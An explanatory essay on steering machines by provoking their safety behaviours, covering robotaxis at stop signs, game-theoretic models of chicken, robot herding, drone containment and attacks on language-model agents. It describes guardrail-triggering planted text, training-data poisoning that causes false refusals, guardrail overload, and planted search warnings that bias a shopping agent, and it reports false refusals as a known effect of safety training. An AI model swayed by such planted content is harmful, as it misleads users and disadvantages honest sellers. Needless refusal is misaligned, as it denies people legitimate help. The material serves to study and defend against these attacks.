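# Steering AI systems by triggering their safety behaviours

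## What does it mean to steer a machine through its safety behaviour?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, and several other American cities. Riley Rojas, who drives in Austin, has noticed that these cars wait a long time at stop signs. In a TikTok video reported by InsideEVs in *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, Rojas said that she goes first when she meets a Waymo at a stop sign, even if the Waymo got there before her, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". The car's makers built it to wait when another vehicle moves into its path, so Rojas can make it wait without tampering with it, sending it a message or having any authority over it.

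Her manoeuvre is a simple example of a general way to control machines. Designers give autonomous systems reactions that prevent harm. Anyone who can predict such a reaction can provoke it, and so influence where the machine goes or what it produces. Roboticists have studied this with mobile robots, and security researchers with drone swarms and language models. They mostly lack a shared vocabulary, so "herding", "denial of service" and "on-policy attack" can all refer to versions of this technique. A few fixed terms make the cases easier to compare.

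### The terms

A *safety behaviour* is an action that a system takes to prevent harm and that its design ranks above its task. The taxi's task is to get its passenger across town, but it waits for Rojas even though waiting delays the trip. Designers choose how high to rank safety, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) compares two algorithms for controlling groups of drones that rank it differently. One puts keeping formation above avoiding collisions. When the experimenters fed false position signals to one drone, a neighbouring drone kept adjusting its place in the formation until it hit an obstacle. The other algorithm puts avoiding collisions first. With this algorithm, interference could leave a drone stuck in place, and in one test a second drone then ran into it. Ranking safety lower gives an outsider less opportunity to steer a system through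 its safety behaviour, but it did not prevent the first crash.

The *trigger* is whatever sets off a safety behaviour, and it can be real or feigned. Rojas's car is a real trigger because it is in the way. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) studied feigned triggers. They built a tool that looks for small falsifications of the position data robots use to keep clear of each other. A single false position could push robots off course or even make them collide. They tested the tool in two simulators and on small real drones.

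The *steerer* is the agent that sets off another's safety behaviour in order to direct it, and the *target* is the agent that reacts. The definition requires intention because safety behaviours are often set off by accident. In November 2026, a driver in San Francisco came across 23 Waymos in a line behind a van. Herger (2026) explains in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* that the van had apparently parked in the lane, and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from going round it. The van triggered the Waymos' safety behaviour, but nobody was using it to direct them, so there was no steerer. Even so, anyone who watched the video of the incident learned that a parked van can hold up a line of Waymos.

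The *response rule* is the mapping from what the target perceives to what it does. Rojas knows one small piece of Waymo's rule, and such knowledge can go out of date. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo used to yield when it reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, but that the fleet has since become much more assertive. Some Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs have noticed the same change, so the stop-sign trick may work less well now. One driver's video also cannot show how many people try the trick, which traffic researchers have had to measure by other means.

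### Three families

One safety behaviour of mobile robots is obstacle *avoidance*. A classic method treats each obstacle within a set distance as pushing the robot away, more strongly as the robot gets closer, and adds that push to the pull of the robot's goal. A robot crossing a yard will therefore bend its path around a crate, and will do the same around another robot that stands there on purpose. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this response. The attack does not depend on which sensor the target carries or which avoidance program it runs, because the attacker only needs to watch how the target moves.

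A vehicle's safety behaviours include *yielding and stopping*. When another car cuts in ahead, a self-driving car brakes to restore the gap. Most human drivers do the same, so a person can also be steered this way.

One safety behaviour of language models is *refusal*. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and developers train it further to decline requests that could lead to harm. The trigger is text, and its link to refusal can be crude. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), models with this training tend to associate words such as "kill" with refusing, whatever the request is about. A model might therefore refuse to answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, which would be a *false refusal*, a refusal of a legitimate request. Most models produce more false refusals as their training against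 harmful output gets stronger.

In a chat, a false refusal is a nuisance, but the user can rephrase. The stakes are higher when the model works as an *agent*, using tools such as a web browser or a mail account to carry out a task over many steps. *PIPES* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a tool call, the tool's result is added to the record of the work so far, and the model chooses its next step from that record. Strangers write much of the record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent's inputs as user messages, the operator's standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool output and messages from other agents. *Untrusted content* is the part that neither the user nor the operator wrote, such as a web page, a product listing or an incoming email. The attacker in *PIPES* controls only one component of one tool response. That can be enough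 for a steerer, since one passage of text can be a trigger.

Many agents also have a *guardrail*, a check around the language model that blocks or replaces its input or output. The guardrail is often a second language model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) calls guardrails of this type the standard safety layer for autonomous agents. Both the original model and the guardrail can refuse, and a steerer can target either.

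### How steering differs from disabling and from instructing

Steering a machine through its safety behaviour depends on the safeguard working, whereas most attacks on safeguards try to make them fail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its training should have prevented, and someone who jams a robot's distance sensor wants it to fail to detect a wall. This distinction is central to *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026), which calls its technique an "on-policy attack" because the model does what its developers want at every step. In the paper's example, a seller truthfully states that a product does not contain a substance that, in fact, does not exist. A shopping agent looks up the substance, finds planted pages that link it to disease, and lowers its rating of every rival product that lacks the same assurance. A filter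 for harmful output finds nothing wrong, because a cautious product recommendation looks harmless.

The harm is also different, because the victim loses access to the service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), an early study of the problem in language models, shows how attackers can use a safeguard's false alarms to block legitimate users. According to its ethical statement, this does not help anyone produce dangerous material, unlike a jailbreak.

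The line between steering and disabling is not always clear. One of the two methods in that 2024 study corrupts the data used to train the model, so that it refuses when it should not. This rewrites the response rule, and it seems closer to sabotage than to steering. Steering can also lead to disabling. Some guardrails let everything through when they run out of computing resources, and *From Shield to Target* warns that an attacker who overloads one has in effect switched it off.

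Instructions also differ from steering in that they work only if the target recognises and follows them. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while it cleared debris. A Waymo approached the stopped cars and edged toward an opening near the patrol cars. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how officers then closed the gap and the Waymo settled back into its lane. Two weeks later Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of intersections under manual control, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car across the opening can stop a robotaxi that doesn't understand an officer's hand signal, because the robotaxi only has to detect an obstacle.

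For language models, the equivalent of the hand signal is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content. Developers counter it by training models to give text from tools less weight than the user's own words. This training appears to give some protection against steering by plain information too, at least in some models, although Davidson and colleagues argue that such defences do not apply to their attack because the planted text contains no instruction. The same warning tended to move the rankings less when it arrived as a search result than when it was in the user's message. With the GPT 5.4 and Grok models, a warning from the search tool mostly left the seller's product ranked the same or lower. Davidson and colleagues think the training is the likely reason.

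"Steering" also has a different meaning in language-model research. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a "steering vector" as a direction that someone adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. This method works inside the model and does not involve triggers.

### Stop, delay, direct

A steerer can use a safety behaviour to stop the target, delay it, or send it where the steerer chooses. Studies and news reports often conflate these outcomes, although the three differ a good deal in what they require of the steerer and what the steerer gains.

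Stopping a system requires the least, since the steerer needs only one trigger that works. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack on systems where a language model answers questions from documents it retrieves. The attacker plants text among the documents to trigger the model's guardrails, so a user who asks an ordinary question gets a reply like "I cannot fulfill your request". The attacker chooses which questions go unanswered but does not control what the user does next.

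Rojas delays the taxi by a few seconds, and it then continues on its route. Drone swarms can lose much more time. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues sent simulated attack drones to disturb swarms running four different algorithms. The attack drones did not ram the swarm's drones or block their destination. The researchers counted a mission as failed if it took more than about twice its usual time or if one of the swarm's drones crashed. They found 42 flaws that led to such failures, so the count covers crashes as well as delays. In one case, the attack drones kept the swarm from finishing its search tasks, and the algorithm kept waiting because its deadline for each task was too long. Shortening the deadline largely fixed this. Guardrails can lose time as well. In *From Shield to Target*, planted text made their analysis so long that responses took up to 148 times as long.

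Only the last effect, sending the target to a place or outcome the steerer chose beforehand, is steering in the full sense. This takes much more knowledge, because the steerer must predict which way and how far the target will turn. The attacking robot of Li and colleagues first approaches its target many times, records each reaction and fits a model of the response rule. It then moves to positions where each evasive turn brings the target closer to a trap, such as a pothole or a cage. The attack succeeded in simulation, with an attacker that was faster than its target and observed it without error. Defenders can also steer attackers. In *Dual-Stage Safe Herding Framework for Adversarial Attacker in Dynamic Environment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team of robots guided an intruder away from a protected area and into a safe region, again in simulation.

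Some cases fall between delaying a machine and controlling it as fully as Li and colleagues did. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), a team of robots surrounds a moving vehicle to keep it from escaping. Hostile robots place themselves so that the team's own collision avoidance pushes its members away from the vehicle. The hostile robots choose the direction of the push, but they don't steer the team's members to a particular spot.

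Among language models, the shopping agent comes closest to full steering, since the seller decides in advance which product the agent should choose. Davidson and colleagues gave models lists of seven items, drawn from beauty products, supplements, job postings and rental listings, and measured how often the seller's item reached the top two. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most of these categories. The researchers supplied the alarming search result themselves instead of planting it on the web, so their experiment shows that such a warning can direct the choice once the agent has found it, but not how often a real search would return it. They also tested whether the models would search for the invented name, and the models that were easiest to steer were among the most likely to do so.

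## Why does a reliable safety behaviour give others control?

The seller who plants a warning for a shopping agent and the driver who pulls out in front of a Waymo both act first and count on a predictable reaction. Game theorists study such situations as *leader-follower games*, or Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and expects the other to make its best reply. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. For every policy A the leader could adopt, the follower has a best response M(A), and the leader picks the A that earns it the most when the follower plays M(A).

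A steerer has an easier version of this problem, because it does not need to work out what would be best for the target. The target's designers have already fixed how the target responds. If r(a) is what the target does when the steerer does a, the steerer looks for the a that maximises U(a, r(a)), where U measures how much the steerer likes the result. Suppose a delivery robot turns right when something stands close on its left, and left when something stands close on its right. A person can then choose which way the robot turns by choosing where to stand. To send it through a gate on the right, they stand close on its left.

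The response rule also limits what a steerer can make the robot do. If nothing in the rule makes the robot approach an object, a steerer can't attract it and has to bring it closer by driving it from the far side. One robot can herd another into a trap this way.

### The game of chicken, with numbers

The game of chicken is the standard model of two road users who both want to go first. Each can push in or wait, and if both push in, they crash. When they choose at the same moment, the game has two stable outcomes, since either player can go while the other waits. The game alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs, but a known response rule does, because a player who knows the other will wait can go first.

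In practice nobody is certain to wait, so the steerer has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Let g be the gain from going first, L the loss in a crash, and p the probability that the other side yields. Waiting counts as zero. The expected result of pushing in is

p × g − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + g).

If g = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Pushing in front of a human driver who yields 99% of the time has an expected result of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. For a car that yields 99.99% of the time, the expected result is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about +0.90. Most people would call both the driver and the car safe, but only the car yields reliably enough to make pushing in worthwhile. The figures are invented, but this pattern does not depend on them.

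How reliable the safety behaviour must be to give a steerer control depends on how much the steerer could lose. The table shows the expected result of pushing in when the gain is 1.

| Chance that the other side yields | Crash costs 10 | Crash costs 1,000 | Crash costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +0.89 | −9.01 | −999.01 |
| 99.99% | +1.00 | +0.90 | −9.00 |
| 99.9999% | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 |

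The argument that reliability creates the incentive applies mainly where a failed attempt would hurt the steerer. A pedestrian in front of a fast car belongs towards the right of the table, someone blocking a slow delivery robot towards the left, and someone steering a language model further left still. A seller whose planted warning has no effect on the model loses little more than the time spent writing a web page, so a trigger that works one time in twenty may be worth trying.

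The effect of exploitation on the number of crashes is less clear. Each push in front of the car in the example is a hundred times less likely to end in a crash than a push in front of the driver. But if everyone did the sum correctly, nobody would push in front of the driver, and the safer car could end up with more crashes of this kind. The loss of time is easier to predict. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes what roboticists call the "Freezing Robot Problem", in which robots make little or no progress in shared spaces because their safety algorithms are too cautious. People learn that they can step in front of such a robot at any time, and it ends up yielding to all of them.

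### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the game of chicken to street crossings in a journal article published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, he writes that pedestrians on most streets currently give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. Crossing involves "an implicit, instantaneous probability calculation: what are the odds of survival?", according to the journal article, as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

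Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose. There is a small chance that a human driver would behave this way, but no chance that a self-driving car would, so pedestrians can step out and make it stop. For the passenger, Millard-Ball wrote, the trip would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". This would slow cars down in dense city centres, where people might switch to walking and cycling. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake, in which case one machine would be controlling another.

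The argument assumes that the car has enough room to brake, given its speed and how far ahead it can see, that it obeys the law and is never distracted, and that pedestrians know all this. Millard-Ball also has in mind a city where most cars drive themselves. He told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving cars on the street.

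The share of self-driving cars might matter if pedestrians cannot tell which cars drive themselves. In the chicken example, self-driving cars yield 99.99% of the time and other cars 99%, so stepping out is worth the risk on average only if self-driving cars make up more than about 91% of the traffic. A pedestrian who can recognise a self-driving car has an incentive to step out in front of it even if it is the only one on the road. Rojas had no trouble telling which car at the stop sign was the Waymo.

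Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, summarise Millard-Ball as showing that when a car always yields, taking the gap is a "dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. This is true only while the car is certain to yield. If it might not, taking the gap can be the worst choice, so the pedestrian's advantage depends on the car's makers keeping the rule unchanged.

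### Why it is weak to give way

The economist Thomas Schelling had explained the general point sixty years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). When both sides would rather concede than have no deal, a bargainer concedes if he expects the other side not to. A bargainer can therefore gain by visibly giving up the ability to concede. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, and shows the seller the bet. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale.

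The same reasoning shows why a reputation for giving way is a disadvantage. Schelling writes that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A government whose negotiators are free to accept any terms can end up conceding disputed points, because its partners know it would rather concede than break off the talks.

Schelling's example from the road uses the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Just before an accident, one party may still be able to prevent it when the other no longer can. If one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and makes sure the other driver realises this, the other driver has the last clear chance and has to yield. A car that always brakes when it can will always take that chance, so a steerer only needs to leave the car with the last clear chance.

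The car's maker has also made a commitment, because it fixed the car's policy before the car met anyone. By Cooper and colleagues' definition, the maker is therefore the leader, and the pedestrians are followers who make their best reply. Leading is normally an advantage, but it does not help the maker, because a player in chicken gains by committing to go first and the maker has committed the car to wait.

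Knowing exactly when another driver will yield can matter as much as knowing that they will. A column published by the operations-research society INFORMS (2011) considers two drivers heading for each other. If one learns that the other always swerves two seconds before impact, they can win every time at no risk by holding on until 1.9 seconds. The column advises players to hide how close they are willing to get. That is hard for a fleet of cars running the same software, because each encounter reveals the limit and every car has the same one. Schelling describes a negotiator with a similar problem, who refuses a small concession because it would change what the other side expects in all their later dealings.

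### Five conditions for a usable lever

Most safety behaviours don't give anyone much control. A steerer can use one to control a system only if the response is predictable, the steerer can trigger it, it takes priority over the system's task, the attempt takes little effort or money, and no later consequence makes the steerer regret it. When steering fails, it is usually possible to identify which of these conditions was not met.

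*Predictable response.* Soni and Fox built a small self-driving vehicle that was deliberately unpredictable. It plays a version of chicken in steps, choosing between slow and fast at each step. It is more likely to yield as it gets closer to a pedestrian, but there is always some chance that it won't. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of it. When the two were heading for a collision, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. This split means little, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. Still, people who could not count on the vehicle yielding usually gave way before they reached it.

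For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and an operator on board held a switch that cut the motors when released. The operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. The vehicle's software had become unpredictable, so they relied on the operator, who was still certain to stop for them.

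The response must also be useful to whoever triggers it. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." A robber can still frighten the driver, but the driver can't unlock the truck or turn off the alarm.

The steerer must be able to produce whatever sets off the safety behaviour. Schelling observes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Fences between the pavement and the road, which Millard-Ball expects cities to consider, would work the same way. Cars would still stop for pedestrians, but pedestrians could not get in front of them. In Davidson and colleagues' shopping experiment, a warning tended to have more effect in the user's message, which the seller cannot write, than in a search result, so this may be another case.

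*Priority over the task.* A trigger is useless if the target carries on with its task anyway. One drone-swarm algorithm ranked keeping formation above avoiding collisions, and a drone running it hit an obstacle. Of the five conditions, designers have the strongest reason to keep this one, because a safety behaviour that gives way to the task will sometimes fail when it is needed.

*The steerer risks little.* Ordinary traffic works largely because this condition doesn't hold. Human drivers nearly always yield, but stepping in front of them is still a bad bet because the rare exception can be fatal. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a scenario of Millard-Ball's in which people keep driving themselves because a self-driving car would be too slow. They give up the chance to read or work on the way so that they can keep the advantage this danger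 gives them over pedestrians.

*The steerer is not remembered or penalised afterwards.* Suppose fines, retaliation or guilt reduce the steerer's payoff by an average of k per attempt. Pushing in is then worthwhile only when p is greater than (L + k)/(L + g). Once k is as large as g, it is never worthwhile, however reliable the target is. In the example, that takes a penalty of 1, a thousandth of the loss from a crash. Such a small penalty can be enough because steering a car usually gains so little, often just a few seconds. When Cooper and colleagues had a virtual car hold up players who had forced it off a one-lane bridge, most of them stopped forcing it off after a few rounds. Rojas, by contrast, described no such consequence, and the next Waymo she met was likely to wait for her too. Waymo can still respond by changing the rule for the whole fleet, as it seems to have done when its cars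 became more assertive.

### What the calculation leaves out

People act on their estimate of p, which may be wrong. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, surveyed 417 drivers, pedestrians and cyclists in Wuhan, a Chinese city where driverless taxis operate commercially in one district. Of these, 80% said they would feel safer with a human than with the automated system handling an emergency. Such distrust protects the car from exploitation, because someone who thinks it yields 99% of the time will wait for it even if the true figure is 99.99%. Overestimating p is dangerous, because a person who believes it is 99.99% when it is really 99% expects to gain 0.90 but loses 9.01 on average. The value of p also varies between encounters, since no software can stop a car that has too little room to brake.

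How much people want to avoid a crash is just as uncertain. Soni and Fox inferred it from their participants' behaviour, and the best fit was equivalent to only three seconds of delay, whereas the vehicle's own software used a value of 100 seconds. The participants knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it, and Soni and Fox suggest that the low figure may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. If a failed attempt is as bad as losing three seconds and a successful one saves one second, pushing in is worthwhile on average whenever the vehicle yields more than 75% of the time. Safeguards that make a machine's mistakes harmless also reduce what people risk by trying to steer it.

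Many people dislike taking advantage of others, though this may not protect machines as well as it protects people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played simple games for money, with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. In one game, if the first player risks cooperating, the second chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for the second player alone. The Americans cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants treated the two alike. In the terms above, guilt is part of k, so for the Americans a reliable machine meant both a higher p and a lower k than a human did. These were single games between strangers, and nobody has shown that the same difference appears at a crossing.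 Guilt may also be too weak to stop people who feel it. In the bridge game, only 32% of players whose opponent never retaliated called their own driving fair, but once these players found that the car would back off, they tended to take advantage at every opportunity.

Law and reputation can also add to k. Jaywalking tickets would do so, and according to Scientific American, the law could make pedestrians who cross illegally liable for the accidents they cause. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018), which also models pedestrians and self-driving cars as players in a game, suggests that cities could need new traffic rules. But the law sometimes supports the steerer. A pedestrian who makes a self-driving car stop at a crosswalk may only be claiming a right of way that human drivers routinely ignore. Millard-Ball expects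 some people to assert that right and others to let the cars through. Concern for reputation seems not to have deterred Rojas, who told the story of her stop-sign trick herself on TikTok.

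## How can one robot herd another through collision avoidance?

Many robots avoid collisions by following a short formula, so one can calculate how far and in which direction a steerer can push them. Roboticists use the term *indirect herding* for moving an agent to a chosen place by using its tendency to keep away from others, as a sheepdog does with sheep. The method needs no access to the robot's software, so a thief could use it on a delivery robot, and a fleet operator could use it on a drone that someone else has taken over.

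### A push from the side

In the classic avoidance method, nearby obstacles push the robot away, and Li and colleagues give the usual formula for the strength of the push. If d is the distance to the obstacle, R the range at which the robot starts to react and k a constant that the designer picks, then

push = k × (1/d − 1/R) / d²

whenever d is smaller than R, and zero otherwise. The robot adds this push to the velocity that would take it to its goal. With k = 1 and R = 2 metres, the push is 0.07 at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and 6 at half a metre, although a real robot's top speed would limit the last of these.

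Suppose an operator sends a target due east at 1 metre per step, and a steerer keeps pace with it, 1 metre to the north. The formula adds 0.5 metres of southward movement at every step. After ten steps, the target is 10 metres further east and 5 metres south of its intended course. The steerer controls the direction of the push by which side of the target it travels on, and the strength by how far away it stays.

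How long the effect lasts depends on the target's task. If the target only follows a compass heading, it stays 5 metres off course after the steerer leaves. If it has a destination, it keeps turning back towards it. Suppose the destination is on the original course, 10 metres further east. At 5 metres off course, the target's own command then has a northward component of about 0.45 metres per step, which cancels nearly all of the push. The steerer has to come closer to push the target any further, and must stay until the target reaches the intended position.

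Some robots use the "dynamic window approach", common in the widely used Robot Operating System, instead of calculating a push. The program scores many combinations of speed and turn for progress towards the goal, distance from obstacles and speed, then carries out the best. An obstacle to the north makes northern paths score worse, so the robot still tends to turn south. Li and colleagues attacked simulated robots of both types.

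### When a filter sets the limits

Another design is the *safety filter*, a layer that changes a robot's intended command as little as needed to keep it safe. Engineers often build these filters on a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h,

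where a is a constant. A larger a lets the filter react later.

Take two robots on a line, with the steerer behind the target and both facing the same way. Let d be the gap between them and D the smallest gap the designer accepts, so that h = d − D. The gap changes at a rate of v_target − v_steerer, and the rule becomes

v_target ≥ v_steerer − a(d − D).

If the steerer drives at 1 metre per second, a is 1 per second, the gap is 1.5 metres and D is 1 metre, then the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A target whose own command is to stand still must instead move away at 0.5 metres per second. A target already driving ahead at 0.8 metres per second would continue at that speed. The target's operator can still choose any permitted command, but the steerer's motion determines which commands are permitted.

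If the steerer keeps approaching, the gap shrinks and the target's lowest permitted speed rises. At a gap of 1.1 metres, that minimum is 0.9 metres per second. Eventually the target travels at almost the same speed as the steerer, a little more than a metre ahead of it. The designer can't prevent this by changing a. A stationary target starts to move when the steerer is 2 metres away with a = 1, and 1.25 metres away with a = 4, but in both cases the target ends up at the steerer's speed. Preventing this would take a different kind of change, such as a rule that depends on how much the robot trusts its neighbour.

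A filter gives a steerer less control than the repulsion formula does in one respect, because a parked robot can block the target but can't push it. When the steerer stops, v_steerer is zero, and the rule lets the target stand still at any gap of at least D. Under the repulsion formula, even a stationary object pushes a target within range.

On open ground, the rule restricts only the part of the target's velocity that points towards or away from the steerer. The target can still move sideways, and may slip past if its destination is behind the steerer. Several steerers can close off these escape routes, because each one adds a restriction, but they can also leave the target with no permitted command. With the numbers above, if two steerers close in from opposite sides, the target would have to move at 0.5 metres per second in opposite directions at once. A single steerer that drives faster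 than the target's top speed can cause the same problem. When no command is permitted, the filter can no longer guarantee safety, and the outcome depends on the fallback the designer chose, such as braking.

### Caging a hijacked drone

Someone who takes over a drone's mission commands may not control its collision avoidance. Many drones run this in a separate low-level layer, typically in hardware or firmware, so that it works independently of the mission software. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026), in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, propose that a hijacked drone's teammates use this layer to keep the drone inside a permitted region. They assume that the hijacker can't switch the layer off or override it.

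In their model, the hijacked drone's next position is the sum of three things:

next position = current position + hijacker's command + combined push from the teammates.

The teammates, whom the paper calls defenders, know the drone's current position, the formula for the push and a limit on the size of the hijacker's command. They don't know which command the hijacker will choose, so they plan for the worst one. This is a leader-follower game in which the defenders move first and the hijacker responds.

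The drone's next position is its current position plus the combined push plus the hijacker's command. If that position lies inside the region permitted at the next step for every command the hijacker could give, the drone can't get out during that step. Petruzziello and colleagues call such an arrangement of defenders a *repulsive cage*.

In the simulation, the permitted region is a disk with a radius of 1.15, and the hijacker can move the drone by up to 0.07 per step in any direction. The drone can therefore end up anywhere within 0.07 of where the defenders push it. To ensure that it stays inside the region, the defenders must push it to within 1.15 − 0.07 = 1.08 of the centre. Because the region moves, this distance is measured from the centre's position at the next step.

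If the drone is 1.12 from that centre, it is inside the region, but the hijacker could take it to 1.19, which is outside, unless the defenders push it inward by at least 0.04. If the drone is only 0.9 from the centre, it can't escape in one step even if no defender is near it. If the region stayed still, the hijacker would need 17 steps to get the drone out from the centre. The defenders therefore don't have to surround the drone at all times, but they must be able to push it inward whenever it gets close to the edge.

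The defenders can also move the drone to a chosen destination. To do this, their combined push must pass the containment test and have a component toward the destination that meets a set minimum. Defenders behind the drone can supply this component, as a sheepdog does when it drives sheep forward.

The hijacker has some of the same power over the defenders, because they run the same avoidance layer. When the hijacked drone flies at a defender, the layer pushes the defender away. Each defender calculates this push and corrects its own command to cancel it, which works as long as the correction is within the defender's limits. The simulated defenders could move up to 0.20 per step, almost three times as far as the hijacker's command could move the hijacked drone.

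The containment test is exact, but it covers only one step. Defenders that pass it now may not be able to reach another cage in time for the next step. For longer periods, Petruzziello and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their defenders have no central computer, so each one estimates the combined push by exchanging messages with its neighbours. The average difference per step between their performance and that of an ideal planner with all the information shrinks towards zero over time, provided that the best arrangement doesn't change too quickly and the errors stay small. The proof also requires a convex cost function, roughly one with a single valley, so that moving downhill always leads to the best arrangement. Petruzziello and colleagues acknowledge that the real problem may not be convex. Even with a small average violation, an occasional escape could still happen.

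The experimental evidence is thin. Petruzziello and colleagues simulated five defenders and one hijacked drone in two dimensions, using a single random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random choices). They plotted how the central planner and two decentralised versions performed, but did not report how often the drone would escape from other starting positions. They also did not test whether any real drone's avoidance layer would survive a hijacking, and the cage works only if it does.

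### A robot that poses as an obstacle

In the attack by Li and colleagues, one robot poses as an obstacle to steer another into a trap. This is the hostile counterpart of the cage that defenders form around a hijacked drone. Those defenders know the avoidance formula from the start, whereas this attacker has to work out the victim's response from outside. Knowing only that robots avoid obstacles is not enough. In one simulation, an attacker that kept pressing the victim from one side lost control of it, partly because small errors in the attacker's predictions added up.

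Besides giving the attacker greater speed and an error-free view, Li and colleagues assume that the victim moves in a regular way and can't detect the attack or respond to it. Even with these advantages, the attacker can't use some places as a trap if the victim steers like a car. On the way there, the attacker would at some point no longer be on the same side of the victim as the victim's destination, so it could do little and the victim would turn towards that destination. Victims that can move in any direction don't have this limitation, but an attacker needs to be much more agile to control them.

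An extended version of the study, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), shows that the attacker can stand still most of the time, because a robot that goes round an obstacle keeps turning for a while without further pressure. The attacker moved in only 20 of 169 steps in one simulated case and 78 of 509 in another. The victim took a somewhat longer path to the trap than under constant pressure, at 6.56 metres instead of 5.52 in the first case. A victim that looked only for a robot continually following it might miss such an attack.

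The extended version also reports trials with real robots, in a laboratory space of 5 by 3 metres. The robots were about 17.5 centimetres wide and could move in any direction. The attacker's top speed was about 43 centimetres per second, twice the victim's. From 200 observations, the attacker estimated the victim's destination to within about 8 centimetres, but its estimate of the range at which the victim reacts was 13% too high. The paper describes two attacks in detail, both with other obstacles in the way, and the victim reached the trap in both. In the first, the victim travelled about 1.5 metres under attack, while the straight-line distance to the trap was 1.2 metres. In the second, the attacker moved in 44% of the steps.

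These trials show that the attack can work on physical robots, but two successful runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the laboratory setup made the attacker's job easier. Ceiling cameras tracked both robots, so the attacker didn't have to locate the victim with its own sensors while moving. The researchers also counted the trap as reached once the victim was within about 22 centimetres of it, slightly more than a robot's width. That would be close enough for a large cage but perhaps not for a small pothole.

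Li and colleagues leave the design of a defence to later work, but they mention that an obstacle staying near the victim for a long time could raise an alarm and make the victim switch to a different way of moving. They designed the less active attack partly to avoid triggering that response. A defender might therefore do better to monitor the effect on the robot's route, for example by checking whether the same object repeatedly diverts the robot from its destination.

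### Driving intruders away

Airports and military bases may want to remove an intruding drone without shooting it down over people. Vishnu Chipade and Dimitra Panagou of the University of Michigan have studied how a team of defending drones could herd it to a safe area instead. Their designs assume that the intruder avoids collisions to protect itself. A drone built to crash into its destination might not avoid collisions, or might give this lower priority than its task, in which case the defenders could not herd it this way.

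*Herding an Adversarial Attacker to a Safe Area for Defending Safety-Critical Infrastructure* (Chipade and Panagou, 2019) places the defenders in an arc behind a single intruder. Each defender pushes the intruder away from itself with the same strength, and the pushes add up. If three defenders spread evenly over 60 degrees each push with a strength of 1, the total is 1 + 2 × cos 30°, or about 2.7. If they spread over 180 degrees, the outer two cancel each other and the total is only 1. A wider arc therefore covers more of the intruder's sides but pushes it forward less strongly. The total push must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of nearby buildings, which the intruder also avoids.

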